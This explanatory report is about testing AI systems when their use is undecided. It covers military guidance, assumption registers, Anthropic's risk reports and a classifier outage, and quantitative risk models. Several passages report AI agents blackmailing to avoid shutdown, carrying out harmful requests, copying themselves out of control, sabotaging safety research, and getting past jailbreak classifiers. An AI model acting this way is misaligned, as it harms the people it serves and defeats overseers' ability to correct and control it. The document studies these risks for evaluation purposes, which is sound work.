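Military testers often have to start work before anyone has decided exactly how a system will be used. They distinguish between developmental and operational testing, as in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Department of the Air Force. Developmental testers check whether a system meets its contract and performance requirements. Operational testers assess whether it can accomplish a mission when representative personnel use it in its planned environment.

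The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office adds the enemy to this definition. Its *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) defines operational testing as evaluating an AI system on representative missions, in a realistic environment and against realistic adversaries. The office has separate frameworks for testing the AI model, its integration into a larger system, and its effect on the people who work with it. Testers can begin work on the model without a full concept of use, but they need one to run an operational test because they otherwise wouldn't know which mission, staff or environment to represent.

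The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to get involved while the system's design and its concept of use, which it calls a "concept of employment", are both still changing. Developers revise machine-learning models repeatedly, and each revision may change what the system is good for. The likely use helps testers decide what to measure, and their results help planners choose a use.

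Suppose a company is developing software to find vehicles in drone footage, and the military has not decided whether analysts will check the results. Early tests show the software raises few false alarms but misses one vehicle in ten. Planners could then decide to use it to direct analysts to likely vehicles but not to declare a road clear. They would still have to test the analysts and the software together. The Department warns that a human monitor must stay effective under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom. People also differ in how far they trust such software, so planners can make the choice and training of users part of the concept.

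The use cannot stay undecided indefinitely. Under the Department's ethical principles, AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and testing must cover safety, security and effectiveness within those uses. The Department interprets this as essentially requiring a concept of employment. Civilian buyers could follow the same rule. Early results can help them choose a use, but they should not declare the system adequate until they have chosen one and repeated any tests the choice affects.

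The guidance has limits outside the military. The Department left problems specific to generative AI to future editions. It can also order its personnel to use a system in a certain way, which a company that sells a chatbot to the public cannot do.

### Operating domains for self-driving vehicles

Developers of self-driving vehicles limit their safety claims to an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, which can include the area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. A developer might claim that its taxis are safe on mapped streets in one city, below 60 km/h and without heavy snow. The developer does not have to test on mountain roads, because it makes no claim about them, but it must show that a taxi will detect when it is leaving the stated conditions and come to a safe stop or hand over control.

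A company could describe a domain for a language model in the same way, for example billing questions in English with no access to medical records. This would give testers a clear set of cases, but the limits would be harder to enforce. A car can check its position against a map, but a model may have only the conversation to go on, and a user may disguise a forbidden request as an ordinary one.

The Department of Defense describes a design that could help, in which an overseer switches between a high-performing machine-learning component and a simpler component known to be safe. In the billing example, the overseer could transfer any conversation that strays from billing to a member of staff. The company would then have to test whether the overseer detects when a conversation strays, and whether staff can handle the number of conversations transferred to them.

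### Four responses to an undecided use

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant before deciding whether staff will use it to draft letters, summarise records, answer patients' questions or advise which patients to see first. The hospital can respond in four ways, and each would let it make a different claim:

| Response | What the hospital could claim if the tests go well |
|---|---|
| Test a worst plausible case | "The assistant is safe enough even if it decides the order in which we see patients and nobody checks it" |
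| Test a spread of cases | "The assistant met our standard in the 12 combinations of task, access and supervision that we tried" |
| Restrict deployment until the use is defined | "The assistant is safe enough to draft letters that a clerk reads, and we block other uses" |
| Test general capability and claim less | "The assistant answers medical questions as well as the one we already have. We have not judged any use" |

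If a model does well in a worst plausible case, that one result can cover many milder uses. Testing such a case makes most sense when the developer cannot control how people use the model, for instance because anyone can download it. But there may be no single worst case. Choosing patients without supervision may be the use where a wrong answer does the most harm, but a letter-writing tool that can read every record and send emails may be worse for privacy. Also, if the assistant fails at choosing patients, the hospital still doesn't know whether it can draft letters, and may reject a useful tool.

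Testers can use a range of cases to see where performance starts to fail. The European Commission requires something similar of developers. Their tests must match the model's expected use, including the tools it will have. Developers must consider the products they plan to build the model into, and any they are still considering. They must also consider known uses of similar models, unless they can rule out similar uses of their own. A developer therefore cannot avoid testing a use by saying that it has not decided.

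But the number of cases grows quickly. Four tasks, three levels of access to records and three degrees of supervision make 36 combinations, before the hospital considers different wards or languages. The Department of Defense warns that AI models can be sensitive to small changes in input, which makes it hard to generalise from particular tests. Good results in two cases may not hold for a case between them. The hospital also can't calculate an average risk, because it doesn't know how often staff will use the assistant for each task.

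Restricting deployment lets the hospital decide how the system will be used instead of guessing. The European Code supports this approach. If a company does not find a model's risks acceptable, it must withhold the model or restrict its release as necessary, then reassess the risk. The company can also start with vetted users and expand access as monitoring results come in. The Frontier Model Forum's examples of limited deployment include sharing a model with trusted partners and capping each person's use at a low level.

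A restriction fails if people do not keep to it. A clerk allowed to draft letters with the assistant may start asking it which patient sounds most urgent. Vetted users may also behave differently from the people who will eventually get access, so a quiet trial may be poor evidence about a wider release. The Forum points out that being able to withdraw a model quickly helps mainly with risks that grow gradually. It helps much less with sudden, severe harm. A temporary restriction can also easily become permanent if nobody is responsible for defining the use, so the hospital should name someone to do this and set a date.

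Testing general capability lets the hospital start immediately and avoid claims it cannot support. The Forum describes one version, called a relative capability assessment, in which developers compare a new model with one they have already evaluated. They can do most of it within days using automated tests. If the new model is clearly weaker than one they judged safe without safeguards, that is useful evidence that its risk is acceptable.

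The comparison becomes less reliable as a model approaches a threshold of concern, where a small improvement in score may matter a great deal. The tests may also miss a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer. The wording can also mislead. The Department of Defense notes that "as well as humans" could mean as well as the average person or the best one, and could refer to people's usual performance or their peak. The hospital's claim is similarly incomplete, since its existing assistant may be safe only because staff use it for simple questions. The hospital still has to decide after testing whether to let anyone use the new assistant.

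A buyer that controls access usually does best to start by restricting use. The hospital could allow only letters, test a range of cases within that use, and require new tests before it allows anything else. A developer that publishes a model for download has to test several bad cases instead and say plainly which uses it has not assessed.

### Asking a model what it would do

Testers sometimes describe a situation to a model and ask how it would behave, which is easier than watching a system at work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are a poor guide to the behaviour of agents, which are models equipped with software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. They describe one test, TrustLLM, in which a model is told that it is babysitting and must choose between keeping the child safe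 and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. A correct choice shows that the model recognises the right answer, but not that it would act accordingly as an agent.

To draw a conclusion about safety from such answers, testers have to assume that the model would behave the same way once it had tools, and that its behaviour in some situations carries over to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first assumption. They compare two versions of a situation in which a company is about to replace an AI model. In the questionnaire, the model reads a short account of the plan, learns that it could secretly copy itself, and has to say whether it would. A working agent would instead receive a fire safety policy, a list of files, chat messages about lunch and a cheerful email about an upgrade. The moral choice would not be spelled out, and there would be no yes-or-no question.

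Acting as an agent differs from answering a questionnaire in more than the inputs. An agent can combine many small actions, each of which may look harmless. It also reacts to their results, and may use memory and planning that the questionnaire did not exercise. Models often change their answers when testers reword a question without changing its meaning. If a model gives two different answers about the same situation, at least one must be a wrong prediction of what it would do.

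Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in which a model with tools scored 27.3% on a set of questions involving time, while a similar model without tools scored 3.9%. In another, a better method of reasoning raised success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. These results show that tools and better reasoning methods can make models more capable, but not that they change models' moral choices. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite tests in which agents resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases to avoid being shut down. That is alarming, but the tests don't show how the same models would have answered a questionnaire.

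The most relevant experiments compare the same model in conversation and as an agent. In one, models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents, without any jailbreak. In another, researchers gave a badly behaved model a standard form of training based on human feedback. It then behaved well in chat tests but not in tasks that required it to act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and the question open, but the evidence is already enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who uses questionnaire answers to declare an agent safe.

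The criticism does not apply to every test that uses a hypothetical scenario. When evaluators imagine an employee who attacks a utility and then have a model attack a practice network, the model's actions are real even though the employee is hypothetical. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also exclude tests of capability from the criticism. A virology exam may be a poor measure of whether a model could help make a weapon, but that would be because the exam covers the wrong skills, not because the model misreported its intentions.

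If a developer sends harmful requests to a chatbot and counts how many it refuses, the result is reasonable evidence about a chatbot that customers will use in the same way, but weak evidence about an agent that can read their email and run programs. A model's answer that it would secretly copy itself is also weak evidence, because the model might never try. A regulator should not declare an agent unsafe on that answer alone, but the answer is a good reason to set up a test in which the model could actually make the copy. Real conduct, including the agent incidents of 2026, is better evidence that an agent is safe or unsafe.

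A developer that tests an agent still needs to know how people will use it. Customers can give a model many different tools and instructions, most of which its developer does not control, and a model that behaves well with one set may behave badly with another. A developer that has tested an agent only with its own tools should limit its claim to those tools or repeat the tests with the tools its customers use.

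## Recording the assumptions that cannot be avoided

A developer that tests an agent with one set of tools and sells it with another is assuming that the difference does not matter. Every finding based on scenarios rests on assumptions like this one, however careful the testers are. Testers can at least record their assumptions and reasons so that others can dispute them. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers who rely on evaluations to publish their assumptions and justify each one. Regulators could halt development if the justifications were too weak.

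Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind any test that finds an existing model safe: the evaluators have considered all the relevant routes to harm, the proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones, and the testers have brought out the model's full ability. Claims about misuse usually need four more assumptions, about the attacker's skill and resources, what the attacker could do without the AI system, whether the attacker adapts to the defences, and whether the safeguards run everywhere the model does.

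### Routes, proxies and elicitation

To justify the assumption about routes, evaluators would have to show that they can find every route attackers would find, because missing even one important route would make the assumption false. As with upper bounds on ability, Barnett and Thiergart think this may be possible for misuse but is much harder for a model acting on its own.

Anthropic made this assumption about misaligned models when it claimed in August 2026 that its threat modelling was sufficient. It listed eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and a model copying itself out of the company's control. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a reader's reconstruction of the argument, finds the support for this claim unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that the company tried hard to think of pathways and found these eight.

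The blogger thezvi (2026) adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic planned its defences with these eight pathways in mind. Success against them is therefore a poor guide to how the company would cope with a ninth. A developer could reduce this problem by finishing its defences first, then asking people who have not seen the list to propose pathways, and counting how many the defences would stop. thezvi also notes that the threat model leaves out harm that a model causes incidentally while pursuing some other goal. thezvi thinks most of the harm around the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was of this kind.

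Reassuring and alarming findings depend on different assumptions about proxy tasks. A reassuring finding requires that a model that fails the proxy would also fail the real task, which is false if there is another way to do the real task. An alarming finding requires that success on the proxy is enough, or nearly enough, for success at the real task. A virology exam might meet the first requirement but not the second, since a model may need the knowledge in the exam to advise a novice, but the novice will need much more than that. To justify either assumption, evaluators must understand the attack at least as well as the attackers do.

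Testers can justify the assumption about elicitation if they have better access to the model than attackers will have, but they should also look for signs that they have missed some of its capabilities. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 outscored the newer and generally more capable Claude Opus 4.6 on one long virology task. This may have been chance, or the testers may not have elicited the newer model's full ability. Anthropic sensibly reported the higher score.

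A claim that also covers the next model needs further assumptions. Developers often plan to watch for warning signs, lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently show rigorously that the lesser abilities will come first, or that the gap will be long enough for developers to react. Developers can avoid these assumptions by letting the claim expire when the next model arrives.

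### The attacker and the alternatives

Evaluators can justify a description of the attacker with evidence from incidents, intelligence work or studies of similar people. The description fails if a different kind of attacker appears. It can also fail when the attackers stay the same, if a model becomes good enough to help people whom earlier models could not.

This seems to have happened to Anthropic's assumption about novices. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation from its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026). The company's 2025 models were too weak to meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research, so it aimed their safeguards mostly at novices. It could no longer give that assurance about its current models. Anthropic had already concluded in its assessment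 of Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A developer should therefore review its description of the attacker with every new model, even if it has learned nothing new about attackers.

The comparison without AI can also become outdated. In a trial that Anthropic reported in February, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with internet access but not Claude scored 25% on the graders' scale. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. If, hypothetically, attackers without Claude would use a rival assistant and score 50%, their score with Claude would be only about 1.3 times as high. To justify the comparison, the organisers would have to give the control group whatever attackers could use when the model is released, and a new free tool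 would make the comparison invalid.

Developers also tend to assume that attackers will keep using the methods the red team tried. The best available justification for this assumption is continuous testing by people with a reason to succeed. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 hackers a month have taken part since May 2025. The company watches for black markets because hackers may not report a jailbreak they can sell for more elsewhere. But participants try to get past the classifiers on eight set questions, while a real attacker might avoid the classifiers by stealing access from a customer who is exempt from them. Similarly, thezvi says there is a good chance that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers went around them.

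The last assumption is that the safeguards run wherever the model runs. Anthropic listed several exceptions in February. One large life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users from the classifiers, a few hundred other users were exempt, and the government version on classified networks did not require classifiers. Developers can justify exceptions like these by vetting the users and watching for stolen credentials, but an exception that nobody knows about weakens the claim much more.

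### Why more testing does not remove them

In February, Anthropic gave three reasons why it found it hard to tell from its models' strong biology scores how much the models would help someone carry out a complex project over several months.

Evaluators are uncertain about who the attackers are and how skilled they are. Running a test a thousand more times will measure the model's score more precisely, but it won't tell evaluators any more about the people who might misuse the model.

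Experts also disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, which Anthropic describes as the ability to translate theory into practice. It includes skills that are hard to write down and that people usually learn by working beside someone experienced. If it matters a great deal, a novice with perfect instructions may still fail in the laboratory, and written tests will exaggerate the danger. But if an assistant can make up for missing experience by answering questions as problems arise, high scores may reflect a real danger.

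The same test result can support either view of whether advice can replace experience. On a set of virology questions with images, Anthropic reported a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 22% for human experts. Someone who thinks advice can replace experience might say this shows that novices now have an excellent adviser. A sceptic might reply that experts who score 22% can still do laboratory work, so the questions must leave out much of what makes them competent. Because even a score of 90% would not settle this disagreement, researchers have to watch people attempt practical work with and without the model to make progress, as some trials do.

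Anthropic's third reason was that it has to use proxies because the real tasks are too dangerous. Better proxies can narrow the gap between the test and an attack, but only an attack would close it. The other two uncertainties are different, because investigators can learn more about attackers and experimenters can learn more about tacit knowledge.

An attack needs scientific ability to succeed, but even a perfect measure of that ability would leave out many other requirements. The attackers must also want to attack, pay for it, get the materials, avoid the police and use the weapon. Anthropic concentrates on chemical and biological weapons for a similar reason. Nuclear and radiological attackers are limited more by access to materials, so knowledge from an AI model would help them less.

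This is a good reason not to treat a high biology score as a prediction of an attack, but it doesn't show that the model's contribution is small. Suppose attackers get the science right in 10% of attempts and everything else right in 2%, and the two are independent. Then 0.2% of attempts succeed. If a model raises the 10% to 40%, 0.8% succeed, which is four times as many, even though more than 99% still fail.

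thezvi is also wary of arguments that multiply unlikely steps. In August, Anthropic argued that a catastrophe from a new kind of weapon would require a well-resourced attempt, success in developing the weapon, and its deliberate or accidental use. It considered each step plausible but unlikely. thezvi replies that Anthropic itself believes the first step is probably happening, and Anthropic did cite credible evidence of secret weapons programmes in February. A group that has everything except the science may need only what the model provides.

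### Dozens of questions over several weeks

Anthropic's view of which jailbreaks matter most depends on an assumption about attackers. It expects that making a biological weapon would take months, and that non-experts would probably need to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks that leave the model's answers detailed and correct, and less about jailbreaks that work only briefly or make the answers worse, because a novice could not rely on those throughout the project.

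The assumption affects where Anthropic spends its money. Its bounty programme pays most for universal jailbreaks, and its contractors search the internet and private forums for them. The assumption also affects how long a failure may last. Anthropic had estimated that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of none that had become public in more than six months, though it had taken longer than it hoped to fix those it found privately.

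Suppose such a jailbreak works on one randomly chosen day in ten. A novice who needs help on 30 separate days would take about 300 days to get it, giving the company many chances to notice, while one who needs help on only one day would wait about ten. If the assumption that novices need help on many days is wrong, a failure rate that looked tolerable may let attackers get the help they need before the company notices.

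Anthropic acknowledges that someone might draw up a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. It says it cannot be confident, but it thinks attackers with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing help. If that assumption were wrong, its classifiers would still reduce the risk, because they are also meant to block brief requests and many jailbreaks seem to make the model's answers worse. But Anthropic would be less confident about how much they reduced it.

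thezvi agrees that prolonged help is probably more dangerous, but argues that one conversation could matter a great deal to someone with a single bottleneck. A group that can do everything except one step doesn't need an adviser for weeks. This objection is strongest for people who already have some training. Whether it applies to novices depends partly on the dispute over tacit knowledge, because people who lack practical skill will probably run into new problems throughout the project and have to keep coming back.

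The two-day planning trial gives Anthropic's assumption some support. Participants who used Opus 4 produced much better plans than the control group, but every participant's plan contained critical failures. The result is less reassuring about later models because Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6. If a future group produced a workable plan in two days, the company would have to give short-lived and narrow jailbreaks higher priority. But stricter blocking of brief questions would affect more legitimate biologists, so the company should not drop the assumption without evidence.

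### Eleven months without the classifiers

In February, Anthropic said it regularly sent identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, and verified that its classifiers blocked the same content on each. It also said that if the classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions, this would be somewhat worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such events to be rare.

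One had been under way since the previous May. Anthropic disclosed it in section 4.5.8.2.2 of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives a detailed account. Anthropic uses human feedback platforms, on which outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The blocking classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

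The cause was a setting, attached to each request, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off blocking and stopped the system from recording the traffic for review, so finding the problem later required going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even people seeking known chemical or biological weapons, the less sophisticated of the two groups in its threat models. Before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a job as a red-teamer with a vendor and used the model without the classifiers.

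Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, The Next Web reports. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

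This conclusion is plausible, since few people want to make such weapons and the contractors had no reason to know that the classifiers were off. But it relies on a small sample of transcripts and on the conversations being short. A red-teaming job was the most obvious way for an attacker to get access, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts (8%). Even if all 30 were harmless, as many as 34 of the 378 could have been concerning, at the 95% confidence level. Short conversations are reassuring mainly if attackers need prolonged help in one conversation. The average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges, so someone could have spread a project over many short conversations.

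The August report described a second failure. After a tip in April 2026, Anthropic found that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Anthropic now rates the February risk from known chemical and biological weapons as low, instead of the "very low" it originally published. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a reading of the report for people in cybersecurity, calls this a quiet change. The change was right even though nobody had found an attack, because the earlier rating depended on safeguards that were not running on all traffic. The company admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as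 a risk surface", and said that finding this gap made other unknown gaps more likely.

More red-teaming of the classifiers would not have revealed the problem, because the classifiers were not running on the feedback platforms. Even if the monthly hackers had failed every time, contractors would still have been using the same models without classifiers. The consistency check also missed the problem because it compared only the three services on Anthropic's list, which did not include the feedback platforms.

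### An assumption register

An assumption register is a table in which each row records one of the developer's assumptions, the evidence for it, what would show that it is false, how the claim would then change, who is responsible for it, and when that person must review it. Anthropic's February report already contained part of one. It listed things the company monitored, such as changes in the number of likely attackers and leaks of customers' keys, but it did not name owners, give review dates, or spell out how each failure would affect the risk rating.

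These two rows are for an invented company that claims its safeguards are adequate against novices seeking known biological weapons:

| Statement | Evidence | Sign of failure | Effect on the claim | Owner | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice needs at least 24 answers, over at least two weeks, to get significant help | Judgement of six specialists, who were not unanimous. A two-day planning trial with last year's model | Novices with one day's access produce a plan that graders consider workable, or an incident shows the same | We withdraw the claim for attackers who need only brief help, and treat short-lived jailbreaks as urgent | Head of biological threat modelling | 31 March 2027, or before the next model's release if sooner |
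| The classifiers screen every request to the model, except from users on the exemption list | Each day we compare the number of requests the model answered with the number the classifiers screened | The numbers differ by more than the exempt requests, or a test prompt gets a harmful answer | We treat the unscreened traffic as access to an unprotected model, and suspend the claim until we have reviewed it | Head of the team that runs the servers | Monthly, and before we open any new way to reach the model |

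The second statement covers "every request, except from users on the exemption list", so it becomes false as soon as someone opens an unlisted way in. If the company had written "the classifiers work the same way on our three services", the statement could have been true throughout Anthropic's eleven-month gap. The company should also count requests on the servers that run the model, because a fault that switches off the classifiers may switch off their records too.

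The sign of failure has to be something the owner could see. "Attackers become more capable" is too vague, and "a successful attack" comes too late. The owner should have the authority to suspend the claim, and preferably should not have a product launch that depends on it. The first row records that the specialists disagreed. If it recorded only the majority's answer, a later reader would have no reason to think the threat model was unsettled.

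A developer may have to keep some rows secret. Barnett and Thiergart would exempt information that could alert attackers to new routes, and Anthropic redacted one of the eight ways it described for an attacker to get prolonged help from a model. The developer can still publish the number of withheld rows and show them to an outside reviewer.

People disagree about what should happen when a developer cannot justify a row of the register. Barnett and Thiergart say that development of high-risk systems should stop unless the assumptions are very likely to hold. They also think nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions about models acting on their own, so their rule could stop much of the work on the most advanced models. Their milder principle is that nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests without that justification. A regulator who isn't ready to halt development could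 apply this principle now by making the developer narrow its claim. A regulator who finds safeguards inadequate should keep a register too.

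## Computing what scenario results imply

A register lists the assumptions behind a verdict, but readers also need to know how much each one matters. Some assumptions can be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the verdict, while a small error in others reverses it. Evaluators can tell them apart by assigning numbers to a scenario and calculating the results.

The basic formula multiplies three quantities:

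expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from each success

This is a simpler version of the formula in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which also accounts for how long attackers persist. The chance that a multi-step attack succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

### One test result under two threat models

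An invented example puts numbers on the dispute about tacit knowledge. An attack requires both knowledge and practical skill. Specialists agree that 8% of attempts succeed without AI, but they disagree about why the rest fail. Under threat model A, most attackers have the skill but lack the knowledge, while under threat model B the reverse is true.

Evaluators then find that an AI model is a good source of the knowledge and estimate that it would raise the chance of getting it right to 0.5 under A and 0.9 under B. Attackers make 0.05 attempts a year, or one every 20 years, and a regulator tolerates at most 0.001 additional successful attacks a year.

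| | A: knowledge is the bottleneck | B: practical skill is the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without AI | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Chance of success with AI | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Added successes per year | 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.016 | 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 |
| Tolerance of 0.001 | Exceeded 16 times over | Met |

If each successful attack costs $200 million, the AI model adds $3.2 million a year to expected losses under threat model A and $100,000 a year under threat model B. Past attacks fit both threat models equally well.

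The regulator can reach a decision without settling the dispute. If A has probability w, the average added risk is 0.016w + 0.0005(1 − w), which exceeds 0.001 when w is above about 3%. The regulator would have to be about 97% sure of B to accept the AI model. A published finding should still give both results, because the average is not the risk under either threat model.

Someone also has to choose the tolerance. In aviation, for example, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). AI developers' policies mostly set limits on what a model can do, so they contain no comparable figure for expected harm.

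### When the threat model itself is wrong

A and B may both be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of disaster is only the probability if the argument behind it is sound. For a threat model, let H be the harm and M the statement that the threat model is right. Then:

P(H) = P(H|M) × P(M) + P(H|not M) × P(not M)

Here P(H|M) means the probability of H if M is true. Suppose evaluators calculate a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. They think there is a 5% chance that their threat model is wrong, in which case the chance of harm would be 1 in 100. The total is:

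0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000595

That is about 1 in 1,700, six times the original estimate, and 84% of it comes from the second term. More tests based on the same threat model would barely reduce the total, which would still be 1 in 2,000 even if they showed that harm was impossible under that model. Halving the chance of error would reduce the total to about 1 in 2,900.

The correction grows as the original estimate shrinks. In an example from Ord and his co-authors, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader should then put the risk at just over one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case. A physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that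 the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster, although nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

Evaluators have to estimate the chance of error themselves. Ord and colleagues suggest separating the chance that the background theory is inadequate, the chance that the specific model is inadequate even if the theory holds, and the chance that someone made a mistake in the calculation. If the theory, model and calculation have 98%, 97% and 99.9% chances of being sound, the whole argument has a 95% chance of being sound. Ord and colleagues also cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A threat model that specialists openly dispute surely has more than a 5% chance of error.

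Ord and his co-authors agree that uncertainty can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but if the estimate is already tiny, almost any alternative is higher. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. If a critic calculates a 95% chance that safeguards will fail, but there is a 20% chance that the calculation is wrong and the chance of failure is really 10%, the overall chance of failure is 78%.

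Evaluators can also reduce the error term with a second, independent argument. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 0.25% of the time, and the total in the first example falls to about 1 in 8,000. Two teams that consult the same specialists and use the same catalogue of attacks will benefit much less, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

Anyone who estimates a 1 in 100 chance of harm if the threat model is wrong should justify that estimate, just as the developer should justify the estimate of 1 in 10,000.

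### What 60 failed runs show

Suppose an AI model attempts an attack on a practice network 60 times and never succeeds. Its true success rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence, evaluators solve (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If all 60 runs fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 4.9%. If the true rate were any higher, 60 failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of this bound, which here is 5%.

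Evaluators can put this limit into the risk formula. At 0.05 attempts a year, a success rate of 4.9% means about 0.0025 successful attacks a year, more than twice the regulator's tolerance in the earlier example. The rate would have to be 2% or less to meet the tolerance, and the evaluators would need 149 runs without a success to show that.

The limit applies only to tasks like those in the test, attempted by the same AI model with the same tools and prompts. It also assumes the runs are independent. If the 60 runs were ten attempts at each of six tasks, and the AI model either always or never solves a given task, the evaluators have made only six independent observations. The model could then solve up to 39% of similar tasks. The limit is also for a single attempt. An attacker who succeeds 5% of the time and tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success.

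By the same calculation, 60 successes in 60 runs show a success rate of at least 95% on those tasks, though not necessarily against real targets.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

In December 2025 SaferAI published nine risk models for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Its method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining the types of attacker, target and attack gives about 560 possibilities. SaferAI selected nine, ranging from amateurs who send phishing emails to states that spy on other governments. It favoured common, realistic attacks in which it expected AI to help.
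2. Divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success, and the damage in dollars. The chance of success is divided further into the steps of the attack.
3. Estimate each factor without AI. SaferAI used incident data mostly from before attackers widely adopted AI, and a specialist reviewed each baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. SaferAI used the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks.
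5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for annual losses.

The reviewers in the third step could have approved whatever they received. To test this, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one specialist, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, though the test involved only one reviewer and deliberate errors.

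SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. If an attacker can try two methods and needs only one to work, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so methods that work 20% and 30% of the time give 44% together. Analysts normally add a "leak" term for routes they have not modelled. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, so their results correspond to P(H|M) and leave out the error term. Omitting the leak can matter a great deal for unlikely attacks. If the modelled routes succeed 1% of the time, a leak of 1% almost doubles the total.

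For the fifth step, SaferAI ran a Delphi study, a structured way of collecting expert judgements in rounds. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists it approached agreed to take part. They considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, which required about 50 estimates from each specialist. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and revised them.

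A simulation combined the estimates by picking an expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, calculating the annual loss, and repeating this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are about average losses, not how much losses vary from year to year.

Human experts were too scarce and expensive for the other eight scenarios, so SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists. In the ransomware scenario, the only one where SaferAI could compare the simulated experts with people, their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated and human estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

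With the best AI of late 2025, risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. SaferAI had chosen scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so this does not show that AI helps with the same share of all cyberattacks. The largest increase was for amateur phishing, even though neither benchmark tests social engineering, the skill of tricking people. Risk fell for spying by states and for ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts' stated reason was that AI tools would hinder the attackers, but SaferAI thinks the fall was partly an artefact, because the experts' ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which left out some of the very high values and lowered the average.

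No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. AI sometimes helped attackers make more attempts and sometimes made each attempt more effective. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts became less certain as they considered more capable AI.

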